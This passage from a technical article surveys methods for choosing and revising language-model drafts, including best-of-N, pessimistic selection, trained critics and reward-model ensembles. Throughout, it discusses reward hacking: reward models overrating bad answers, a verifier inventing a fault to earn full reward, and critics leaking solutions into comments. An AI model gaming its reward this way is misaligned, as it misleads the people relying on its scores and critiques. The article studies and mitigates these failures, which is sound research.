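Labelling 32 answers to each of 300 prompts takes 9,600 labels, which is easy for a program but a lot of work for people. For essays or letters, readers can instead rate only the answers that best-of-N would return at a few values of $N$, such as 1, 4, 16 and 32. That takes at most four ratings per prompt, and fewer when the same draft is returned at several values. These ratings show whether quality is still rising with $N$, but they don't give a detailed picture of $Q$.

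### Hedging instead of capping

A cap limits the number of drafts. Several other methods draw more drafts but don't always choose the one with the highest score. These methods leave the reward model's errors in place, while ensembles try to reduce those errors by combining several reward models.

*Soft best-of-N* picks draft $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-Poisson*, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, generates one draft plus a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, then picks the one with the highest score. The average number of drafts therefore doesn't have to be a whole number and can be, say, 3.3. When the scores are uniformly distributed, this comes very close to the best possible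 trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence. It doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, since true quality still falls if $\mu$ is too large.

The same paper's HedgeTune algorithm chooses $N$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$. It uses answers with both a proxy score and a true one, and looks for the setting where true quality stops rising. For best-of-N, this is the solution of

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

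In the worked example, the solution is $N = 3.26$, which rounds to the three drafts found earlier. Soft selection does slightly worse. Even with a very large pool and the best $\lambda$, choosing by quantile gives a quality of about 0.573, compared with 0.591 for best-of-3, because it always puts some probability on the bad top 5%. Someone who knew $Q$ exactly would avoid that top 5% and get a quality of 0.7. All the methods always favour higher scores, which is sensible when the estimate of $Q$ is rough.

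*Pessimistic selection* comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They bound how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal system. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the generator's answers, and $C$, the *coverage*, measures how hard it is to draw a good answer. If the generator is right a tenth of the time and the ideal system is always right, $C$ is 10. The first term shrinks with more drafts because a good one is more likely to be among them. The second grows because the drafts include more badly overrated ones. The best $N$ is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so halving the error raises it by a factor of about 1.6. A builder can't calculate $N$ itself this way because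 the constants are missing.

Their algorithm gives each draft the weight

$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r_i - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and the algorithm chooses the cutoff $\tau$ so that the weights average 1. It then draws an answer with probability roughly in proportion to its weight. Take four drafts with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.2$, the chances of choosing them are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With $\beta = 1$, they are much closer, at 18%, 23%, 28% and 33%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the top draft always wins. For any fixed $\beta$, there is a level of quality below which the method can't fall however large $N$ becomes. Best-of-N has no such guarantee.

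*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjusts the caution for each prompt. It looks at how the highest scores cluster below the maximum possible score. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1 and sorted from the highest down, it calculates

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

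where $K$ is about $\sqrt{N}$ and $\kappa_0$ is a setting. An $\alpha$ of 1 means soft best-of-N, and an $\alpha$ of 2 means pessimistic selection. If the five highest scores are 0.88, 0.85, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80, then with $K = 4$ and $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 1.74, which is cautious. If they are 0.45, 0.43, 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40, $\alpha$ is 1.32. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, but they mean that many scores are close to the maximum, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors above.

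| Method | What the builder needs | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap from the audit | labelled answers from the same generator | 9.2 points over best-of-32 in the six bad pairs |
| Soft best-of-N by rank | the same | 9.2 points in the same six pairs |
| HedgeTune | true and proxy scores for one calibration set | about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from about 50 drafts, in a simulation where the top 5% of scores mislead |
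| Pessimistic selection | the maximum score, and a tuned $\beta$ | with 8,192 drafts and a weak reward model, a 0.9% gain in accuracy on school mathematics where best-of-N lost 5.6% |
| Best-of-Tails | the maximum score, and tuned settings, but no labels for each new prompt | better peak quality than pessimistic selection, without best-of-N's decline, at up to 1,024 drafts |

Most of these gains are over best-of-N with far too many drafts, and best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ would be harder to beat. Huang and colleagues compared pessimistic selection at its best $\beta$ with best-of-N at a fixed 8,192 drafts. Pessimistic selection did better in eight of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. With a stronger reward model on the same school mathematics, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimistic selection 12.4%.

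Gui and colleagues left pessimistic selection and Best-of-Tails out of their comparison. They say pessimistic selection needs the generator's probabilities for each answer, but its published algorithm uses only samples and scores, so someone could test it on the same pools.

A cap on the number of drafts is the natural first choice for a refinement loop. It matched soft best-of-N in the cases that mattered, and writing fewer drafts saves money. Best-of-Tails is a poor fit for the typical loop because its estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and TPO usually scores only 15.

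### What changes when drafts are revised

TPO scores 15 answers with two rounds of five drafts, and 120 with five rounds of 20. The best-of-N curve at 15 or 120 is not a reliable guide to the expected quality, because revised drafts are not independent draws from the generator's original distribution. Every draft in the second round follows advice from the first.

That advice also makes higher scores reachable. Suppose the original drafts' scores follow a bell curve, and one round of advice raises the average by two standard deviations without changing the spread. The best of five revised drafts will then score about 3.2 standard deviations above the original average. It would take roughly 800 independent drafts to reach that score, while the loop has scored ten. If the reward model overrates answers that score as high as the top 0.1% of the originals, this loop has about a 52% chance of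 picking one in its first round of revision, compared with 1.5% for best-of-15.

The usual limit on distance from the original generator fails for the same reason. For best-of-N, it follows from the density of the winner's quantile:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-N can't exceed this value, which is 1.8 for 15 drafts and 3.8 for 120. It grows slowly because selection can only choose among answers the generator already writes. Advice can increase the divergence much faster. If a generator opens a letter with a poem once in a million drafts, and a critique makes it do so every time, the divergence is at least $\ln(10^6)$, or 13.8, after a single revision.

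A builder who can read the generator's token probabilities can measure the shift directly. For each revised draft, the builder subtracts its log-probability under the original prompt from its log-probability under the revision prompt, then averages the differences across drafts. The average measures the effect of the advice before any selection, but it doesn't give a safe limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning and best-of-N improved and then over-optimised at different rates as divergence grew, so a threshold from one method may not suit another.

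The guarantee for pessimistic selection has a similar gap. Its error term $\varepsilon$ is an average over the original generator's answers, but the reward model may be much less accurate on revised ones.

Drafts also become more alike as a loop proceeds, which makes them harder to rank. Take the earlier example of a reward model that picks the better of two drafts 75% of the time. Under the same assumptions, quality and error have equal variance among the first drafts, so half of any gain in score is real. If revision cuts the variance in quality to a quarter of its original value and the errors stay as large as before, only a fifth of a gain in score is real, and accuracy falls to 65%. The same amount of selection then improves quality much less, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

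Unlike best-of-N, TPO is also affected by errors at the bottom of $Q$, because its critique depends on the lowest-scoring draft as well as the highest. If the reward model gives its lowest scores to short, correct answers, the generator receives a good answer labelled "rejected" and has to explain what is wrong with it. An audit for TPO should therefore also compare the quality of the lowest-scoring drafts with the average.

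A noisy verifier creates a related danger in step-by-step beam search, because the partial solutions that survive may all share the same overrated step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a wider beam can lower accuracy. Its method builds several solutions independently and takes a majority vote on the answer. Within each solution, it proposes a step and accepts it with a probability that depends on the step's score and on a prediction of whether the solution can still succeed. After five rejections, it makes a weighted choice among the five. On average, this was more accurate than the other methods tested, including beam search. A refinement loop could likewise keep several separate lines of revision, but these results concern unfinished solutions that the generator extends, and revising a finished draft may work differently.

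### Estimating the curve again for each round

Part of the theory does carry over. Within one round of TPO, all the new drafts come from the same revision prompt, and the generator writes them independently. The quantile identity therefore holds for the choice among them, with a separate curve $Q_d$ for round $d$:

$$V_d(N) = \int_0^1 Q_d(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

This suggests re-estimating $Q$ on each round's drafts. The proposal is an inference from best-of-N theory and has no experimental support of its own.

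To try it with a loop that uses five drafts per round, a builder could generate 20 drafts per round on a set of test prompts, let the loop continue from a random five, and use the other 15 only for measurement. People or a program then label three drafts from each round: a random one, the highest-scoring of the five, and the highest-scoring of the 20. Three rounds on 100 prompts require about 900 labels. The results below are invented.

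| Drafts | Random draft | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| After one round | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| After two rounds | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The second round still improves the average draft, from 0.60 to 0.63, so the critique is helping. But the draft with the highest score is now worse than a random one. A builder who looked only at the answers the loop returns would see quality fall and might wrongly blame the critique. The best setting here is one round of five drafts. If a second round is worthwhile for other reasons, a different evaluator should choose the answer.

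The chart-reproduction loop peaked after three rounds and the essays got worse in the fifth, so the number of rounds needs a limit as well as the number of drafts. This measurement separates worse drafts from worse choices by the reward model, which those two results do not.

The curves also depend on each other. Using 20 drafts in the first round would produce different winners, different advice and a different $Q_2$, so the last column shows only the effect of changing the final choice. To compare five drafts per round with 20 throughout, the builder has to run the whole loop both ways. The builder should also label the answer the loop returns, because TPO picks it from the drafts of all the rounds together. Later drafts tend to have higher scores, so TPO will usually pick an overrated answer from the last round over a good one from the first.

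If you have no labels, the smaller TPO setting is the safer starting point. The larger setting hardly improved TPO's mathematics results, and much of the extra search happens in later rounds, where a reward model tested on ordinary drafts is least reliable.

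## Training a critic that catches real errors

A smaller budget limits the harm a bad evaluator can do, but it doesn't help the evaluator catch mistakes. On hard tasks, existing models may not be good enough. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on checking 888 advanced proofs that experts had already marked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections gave a wrong or incomplete reason. A generator that follows such feedback may rewrite a correct step.

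The remaining option is to train a critic for the task. Labeling good criticism is much harder than marking drafts right or wrong with an answer key.

### Rising scores, flat accuracy

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both generator and verifier. In each round, the verifier accepted or rejected the answer and commented on it. The generator revised rejected answers, and the loop ended at the first acceptance or after 20 rounds. They tested the loop on problems that Qwen3-8B usually fails. The model solved the "hard" mathematics problems in fewer than a fifth of its attempts and the "hardest" ones in none of 32 attempts.

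The untrained verifier's scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stayed flat. The essay experiment showed a similar gap, but differences in taste can't explain this one, because the held-out measure is whether the answer is correct.

In one problem, a sequence starts 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and each later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The generator took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The untrained verifier accepted this, but the right answer is 1347, because the later starting terms stay in the average for longer and so count for more. On another problem, the verifier rejected a wrong answer of 54, but in its comment it recalculated 54 and concluded that the answer was correct, so the comment was of little use to the generator.

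### Imitating a better-informed version of itself

Right-or-wrong labels can train a verifier's verdicts, but they don't show where a plausible solution fails. Wu and Raghunathan get that information from a reference solution. A model can often find a flaw it would otherwise miss by comparing the attempt with a correct solution, because it no longer has to solve the problem. Their method, *self-trained verification* (STV), trains the verifier to write the same critique without the reference that it would write with it.

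The same model plays two parts. The student sees the problem $x$ and the generator's attempt $y$, as it will in use. The teacher also sees the reference solution $y^\star$. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STV}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x,y,y^\star)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the student's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the generator's attempts at the training problems. $V_\theta$ and $V^\star$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to every possible verdict and comment. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The second term is reinforcement learning on the verdict alone, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise,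 and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts.

The student learns from text it writes itself, while the teacher supplies better probabilities. Wu and Raghunathan also tried training the student to copy the teacher's finished comments, but this brought no gain. They think a student trained that way goes wrong once its own wording departs from the teacher's. Once trained, the verifier works without a reference.

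### What the trained verifier gained

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. The science questions come from SciKnowEval, a benchmark covering chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier for these questions in the same way.

| Set-up | Hard maths | Hardest maths | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | – | – | 11.5 | 1.5 |
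| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 20.6 | – | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with STV verifier | 27.4 | 5.5 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 17.8 | 2.7 | 25.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | – | – | 23.6 | 8.0 |

On the hard mathematics problems, STV improved on the untrained verifier by a third. The paper's claim that STV roughly doubles accuracy can only apply to the hardest set. The comparisons with larger models are also less striking because each larger model answered once, while the 8B model could write 21 answers and read 20 critiques. Writing 21 answers with an 8B model takes roughly five times the computation of writing one answer of the same length with a 32B model.

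In a fairer test, Wu and Raghunathan compared $r$ rounds of revision with best-of-N sampling at $N = r+1$, using the same verifier in both. Revision beat sampling with the ordinary Qwen3-8B generator, which it had failed to do with the untrained critics in JETTS. It lost with a version of the generator that had been through extensive reinforcement learning on single answers. They suggest that this version never learned to use feedback. Revision won again once this version was trained further inside the loop, with the verifier's comments in its prompt. A builder whose generator has had heavy training on single answers should therefore run this comparison before training a better critic.

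STV also made acceptance more reliable. *Coverage* is the share of answers the verifier has accepted so far, and *precision* is the share of those that are right. At equal coverage, the trained verifier's precision was three to five times higher, and its precision increased as the loop accepted more answers. But many accepted answers are still wrong. With the ordinary generator, about 16% of final answers across the two mathematics sets were right, so if the verifier accepted half of them, at most a third of the accepted answers could be right.

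The trained verifier can be smaller than the generator. A 4B verifier with STV reached 26.4% on the hard problems, close to the 8B verifier's 27.4%. A 1.7B verifier reached 21.7%, slightly above the untrained 8B model.

### Better verdicts or better comments?

STV changes both the verifier's verdicts and its comments. To measure the effect of the comments alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with correct ones from the answer key, so the loop accepted every right answer and no wrong ones. In the baseline, the generator received only a message that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Comments from the untrained verifier raised accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 points over that baseline, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

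The STV verifier led the untrained one by 6.8 points when it used its own verdicts. If the effects add up, about half of that lead comes from better comments and half from better verdicts. No test separated the two effects on the science questions, where the gain was much larger, so better verdicts alone may explain most of that gain.

The 5.2 points came from comments that needed no training, which is good news for anyone whose task has tests or an answer checker. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, solved 7.88% of the problems at the first attempt. Revising from the raw test results raised this to 8.97%, and having the same model first write a critique based on those results raised it to 11.76%.

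STV's comments can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In one problem about a watch that loses time, the generator mistook the time shown by the watch for real time. The trained verifier correctly rejected the answer, but it said that the elapsed time of 140 hours was wrong and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure. It then mentioned "actual elapsed time", which is close to the real error. Imitation may encourage comments like this, because the teacher writes with the confidence of someone who has read the solution, and the student can learn that tone without being able to work out the facts.

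### Paying the critic for the revision

Xie and colleagues trained their critic to improve the generator's next draft, which is what a refinement loop needs. The critic writes several comments on one program, and the generator, whose weights stay fixed, revises the program once for each comment. A comment gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes comments that score above the group's average more likely. The critic's input never includes the tests, so it can work without them after training.

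Before this stage, the critic was trained to copy comments written by a model that could see the test results. The table compares the two stages after one revision. The middle columns are percentages of all programs, and the verdict score is an F1 averaged over passing and failing programs.

| Critic | Verdict score | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 7.88 |
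| Untrained | 61.2 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Trained to copy comments | 68.6 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Then rewarded for the revision | 69.1 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

Copying greatly improved the critic's verdicts but didn't improve the final programs, because the critic led the generator to break almost as many programs as it repaired. The revision reward hardly changed the verdict score but reduced the number of broken programs by more than two-thirds. Three rounds with this critic raised accuracy to 15.15%.

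Breakages matter more the longer a loop runs. Suppose each round repairs a share $r$ of wrong answers and breaks a share $d$ of right ones, and the loop never stops early. Accuracy settles at the point where repairs and breakages balance:

$$p_\infty = \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Xie and colleagues simulated a weak critic with $r = 0.15$ and $d = 0.3$, and a strong one with $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.1$. The formula limits them to 33% and 75%, however many rounds the loop runs. Real loops will usually settle lower because the easy repairs come first.

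Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, combined the two kinds of reward for mathematics:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}}$$

The first term of the reward is 1 for a correct verdict. The second is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only when the critic has rejected a wrong answer. To save computation, training used verdicts alone for the first 600 steps and added the revision reward for the last 300. *Critique-RL* uses the same order.

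Their ablation suggests that most of the accuracy gain came from verdict training. With Qwen2.5-14B as generator, accuracy on AIME 2025 after one revision rose from 14.4% without a critic to 18.5% with the verdict-trained one. Another 300 steps of verdict training brought it to 19.6%, while 300 steps with the revision reward brought it to 21.2%. The revision reward thus added 1.6 points over extra verdict training, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other mathematics sets. With a stronger reasoning model as the starting point, adding the revision reward changed the results by between −0.7 and +1.2 points.

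Wu and Raghunathan, by contrast, found that verdict training alone helped only marginally. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues' critics learned to write much longer critiques, and the extra checking could account for part of their gain. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen-based critic went from about 500 tokens per critique to 3,500, and the one built on the stronger reasoning model went from about 3,000 to 8,000.

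*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed results from rewarding judgements alone. Its verifier rates two solutions from 0 to 10, with a logarithmic penalty that punishes confident mistakes heavily. The ratings became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the verifier's comments were used to guide a final answer, gpt-oss 20B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 65% to 71%, a gain of about two questions. But Qwen3-8B rose only from 67% to 68%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 77% to 76% on AIME 2024.

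A critic rewarded for the revisions it prompts can earn the reward by solving the problem and putting the answer in its comment, which makes it a second generator. Tang and colleagues checked for leaked solutions in the examples they used before reinforcement learning. A builder should also check how often the trained critic gives away the answer, and whether it would do better answering the question itself.

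### Grading the criticism

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper on DeepSeek's proof-writing model, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They noticed that if the verifier was rewarded for the right score, it could invent a fault in a flawed proof, predict the right low score and still receive the full reward.

Their answer was a *meta-verifier*, a model that reads the verifier's criticism and judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of criticisms to train it. The verifier's reward then became a product:

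$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required form, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 minus the distance between the predicted score and the expert's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Before $R_{\text{meta}}$ was added, a critique that invented a fault but predicted the correct score received a reward of 1. It now gets 0, because the three terms are multiplied and the meta-verifier grades it 0.

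The average quality grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both these grades and the reward, so the improvement is a gain in a proxy score and doesn't show how much better the revised proofs became.

Wu and Raghunathan didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they tested the idea in their own loop with GPT-5.2 instead and found little effect. This is a weak test of the method because GPT-5.2 hadn't been trained on expert grades of criticisms. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 rejected an invalid proof for a sound reason only 50.8% of the time. Judging someone else's criticism is probably easier than finding the fault, but this result is still a reason to doubt GPT-5.2 as a substitute.

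Kong and colleagues also provide the best evidence for meta-verification. Their meta-verifier was given the experts' annotations and agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. Compared with rewarding verdicts alone, using its grades in the reward raised the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, and the share of valid proofs that it accepted from 65.5% to 66.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the first gain amounts to fewer than five proofs.

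These findings are compatible because Wu and Raghunathan measured answers after revision, while the other two teams measured criticisms and verdicts. A meta-verifier grounded in expert marks probably makes a verifier somewhat more accurate, but nobody has yet isolated the effect of that added accuracy on the revised answer.

The rest of Kong and colleagues' recipe contributed more. Experts had annotated mostly flawed proofs, and adding more of these annotations made the verifier reject so much that it accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as positive examples raised that to 81.4%, while the verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs. Requiring eight separate passes to agree before accepting a proof then raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs to 85.0%, but lowered the acceptance rate for valid ones by two points. The resulting verifier, built on a 35B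 model, outperformed GPT-5.5 on the same 94 proofs.

### Trained verifiers in proof-writing systems

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses one model to write, check and revise proofs. For each problem, it starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then writes eight separate revisions of each of the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, using a different critique for each revision and preferring critiques that found a fault. Checking the resulting 512 proofs 64 times each takes almost 33,000 critiques per round. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts judged the final proofs, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

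*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) uses a similar design with three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal line. It accepts a proof only if two specially trained versions each check it eight times and give it full marks every time. Otherwise it revises the 16 best proofs so far, for up to eight rounds.

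Of 30 practice problems, 13 had an accepted proof after the first round and 23 after one round of revision. Doubling the number of independent first attempts from one version of the model, under a slightly looser acceptance rule, added just one problem. Revision with a good critic therefore seems to have produced accepted proofs here that more sampling could not.

Moshkov and colleagues accept a proof only if it passes all 16 checks, because a wrong acceptance ends the search, while a rejected proof stays in the pool. On 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 checks accepted 17.0% of the wrong proofs and rejected 59.4% of the right ones. A jury of three other language models decided which proofs were right, so these figures miss errors that all the models share.

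All 24 checks, including eight from the third version, gave full marks to a practice proof that a counterexample refutes. At the Olympiad, the system's verifiers and the outside jury both put the total at about 32. The official graders gave two more points, one each on Problems 3 and 6.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for long research problems, rejects a proof if it has one concrete fatal flaw, however many reviewers approve it. The system then revises the proof if the strategy still looks sound, or goes back to exploring if the flaw undermines the strategy. A simpler loop could use the same rule, since a comment such as "this lemma is false" is more a reason to write a new draft than to edit the old one.

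### What training a critic requires

STV needs a reference solution for every training problem, but some tasks, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer. Planted errors are another source of training data. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into correct formal statements of mathematical problems, so they knew where each one was and how to correct it. Their 8B critic located the error 75% of the time and corrected it 73% of the time. But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as Malik and colleagues found with reward models.

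For open-ended writing, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic when a judge prefers the revised answers to the original. This removes the need for an answer key but brings back the problem of exploitation, because the critic learns to steer the generator towards whatever the judge overrates. The strong results for trained critics come from mathematics, science questions and code, where a known answer or a test can verify the output. Wu and Raghunathan leave code, open-ended reasoning and larger models as open questions for STV.

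The STV verifier's precision kept rising over 20 rounds, whereas exploitation would have lowered it. But a trained critic is fixed, so the generator may still find its blind spots in a longer search or with thousands of drafts, as Moshkov and colleagues' refuted proof suggests. Variety also decreases. When Wu and Raghunathan counted a problem as solved if any of many parallel runs solved it, results peaked and then declined over successive rounds, with later peaks on harder problems.

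Shao and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the verifier as the generator improved. They had the current verifier check each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to test whether the faults it reported were real. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, they labelled the proof with that score. If no check found a real fault, they labelled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every check misses a flaw, the procedure labels the bad proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it. Anyone who retrains a critic on its own labels should therefore still have experts read some of the proofs that passed every check.

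## Using several evaluators and evidence from outside the loop

If a critic always misses a flaw, checking again with the same critic won't help, but a different evaluator might catch it. Extra evaluators add little when they make the same mistakes as the existing ones. A builder can also bring in information that no evaluator can get by reading the draft, such as the result of running a program.

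### Combining the scores of several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same draft, together with a rule for combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. One takes the mean score $\bar R$, and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty that grows as the $k$ models disagree:

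$$R = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

The invented scores below use $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Draft | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| B, which only model 1 overrates | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| C, which all three overrate | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 1.90 |

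Between A and B, the mean picks B because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The minimum and the variance penalty both pick A. With C in the pool, every rule picks C, because all the models give it similarly high scores.

The minimum and the variance penalty also need scores on a common scale. Preference training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so model 3 might score every answer to this prompt five points higher. The order of the means wouldn't change, but model 3's score would never be the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this in training by adding a term that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero. With downloaded reward models, a builder can rescale the scores as for the cross-scoring table, but separately for each prompt, using that prompt's first drafts as the reference. The reference should stay the same in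 every round so that scores from different rounds can be compared.

### What the early experiments found

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7B reward model in place of human raters. They ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. At that budget, ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30%. The gain was as high as 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to roughly imitate disagreement between people. With those noisy labels, quality as judged by the 7B model still rose and then fell when the ensemble used its mean score, but using the minimum score or penalising variance between the scores prevented the decline. A loop that scores 15 drafts has far less over-optimisation to prevent, so its gain would probably be smaller.

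To study where the differences between reward models come from, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its picks much lower than models from the same run did. Two models from different runs gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

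Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. After reinforcement learning, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, because all the ensemble members shared the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked worse than taking the mean or the median, so these two studies don't settle which rule for combining scores is best.

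An ensemble takes less compute if its members are small scoring layers on one shared model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three such layers and reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. But the layers share everything the model learned in pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the most useful differences between reward models come from pretraining. This is another reason to shortlist reward models with different base models.

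### How correlation limits an ensemble

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out a simple case that shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. Suppose $m$ models each compare a right answer with a wrong one. Each model's margin in favour of the right answer follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two models' margins have correlation $\eta$. If the builder adds up the margins, the ensemble picks the right answer with probability

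$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The table applies the formula to models that are each right 75% of the time.

| Correlation between models | 1 model | 3 models | 10 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

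Two independent models would reach 83%, the same as an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.5. A builder who can add only one more evaluator should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes, even if it is slightly less accurate on its own.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to set the weights, the *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*, or SLOP. The generator writes a set of answers, and the method picks answer $y_j$ with probability proportional to

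$$\exp\!\left((\omega_1-1)\,s_1(y_j)+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\omega_i\,s_i(y_j)\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the generator's log-probability for the answer, and the other $s_i$ are scores from reward models or log-probabilities from other language models. The formula subtracts 1 from the generator's weight because answers to which the generator assigns high probability already appear more often in the set. All the weights $\omega_i$ start at 1, and an optimiser then adjusts them to raise the expected quality of the chosen answers on about 200 prompts with known correct answers. This extends HedgeTune, which tunes a single setting, to several evaluators.

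A weight can become negative. Wang and colleagues tested a vision-language model on multiple-choice science questions, pairing it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. When that accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the calibration made a high score count against an answer.

In the main test, four small language models scored answers to GSM8K school mathematics problems by the probability they assigned to the text. The table shows accuracy on 1,119 problems, averaged over sets of 20 to 200 answers. The best-of-N column shows the best result from several versions, which used the models' scores individually or added together.

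| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Best-of-N | SLOP, highest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
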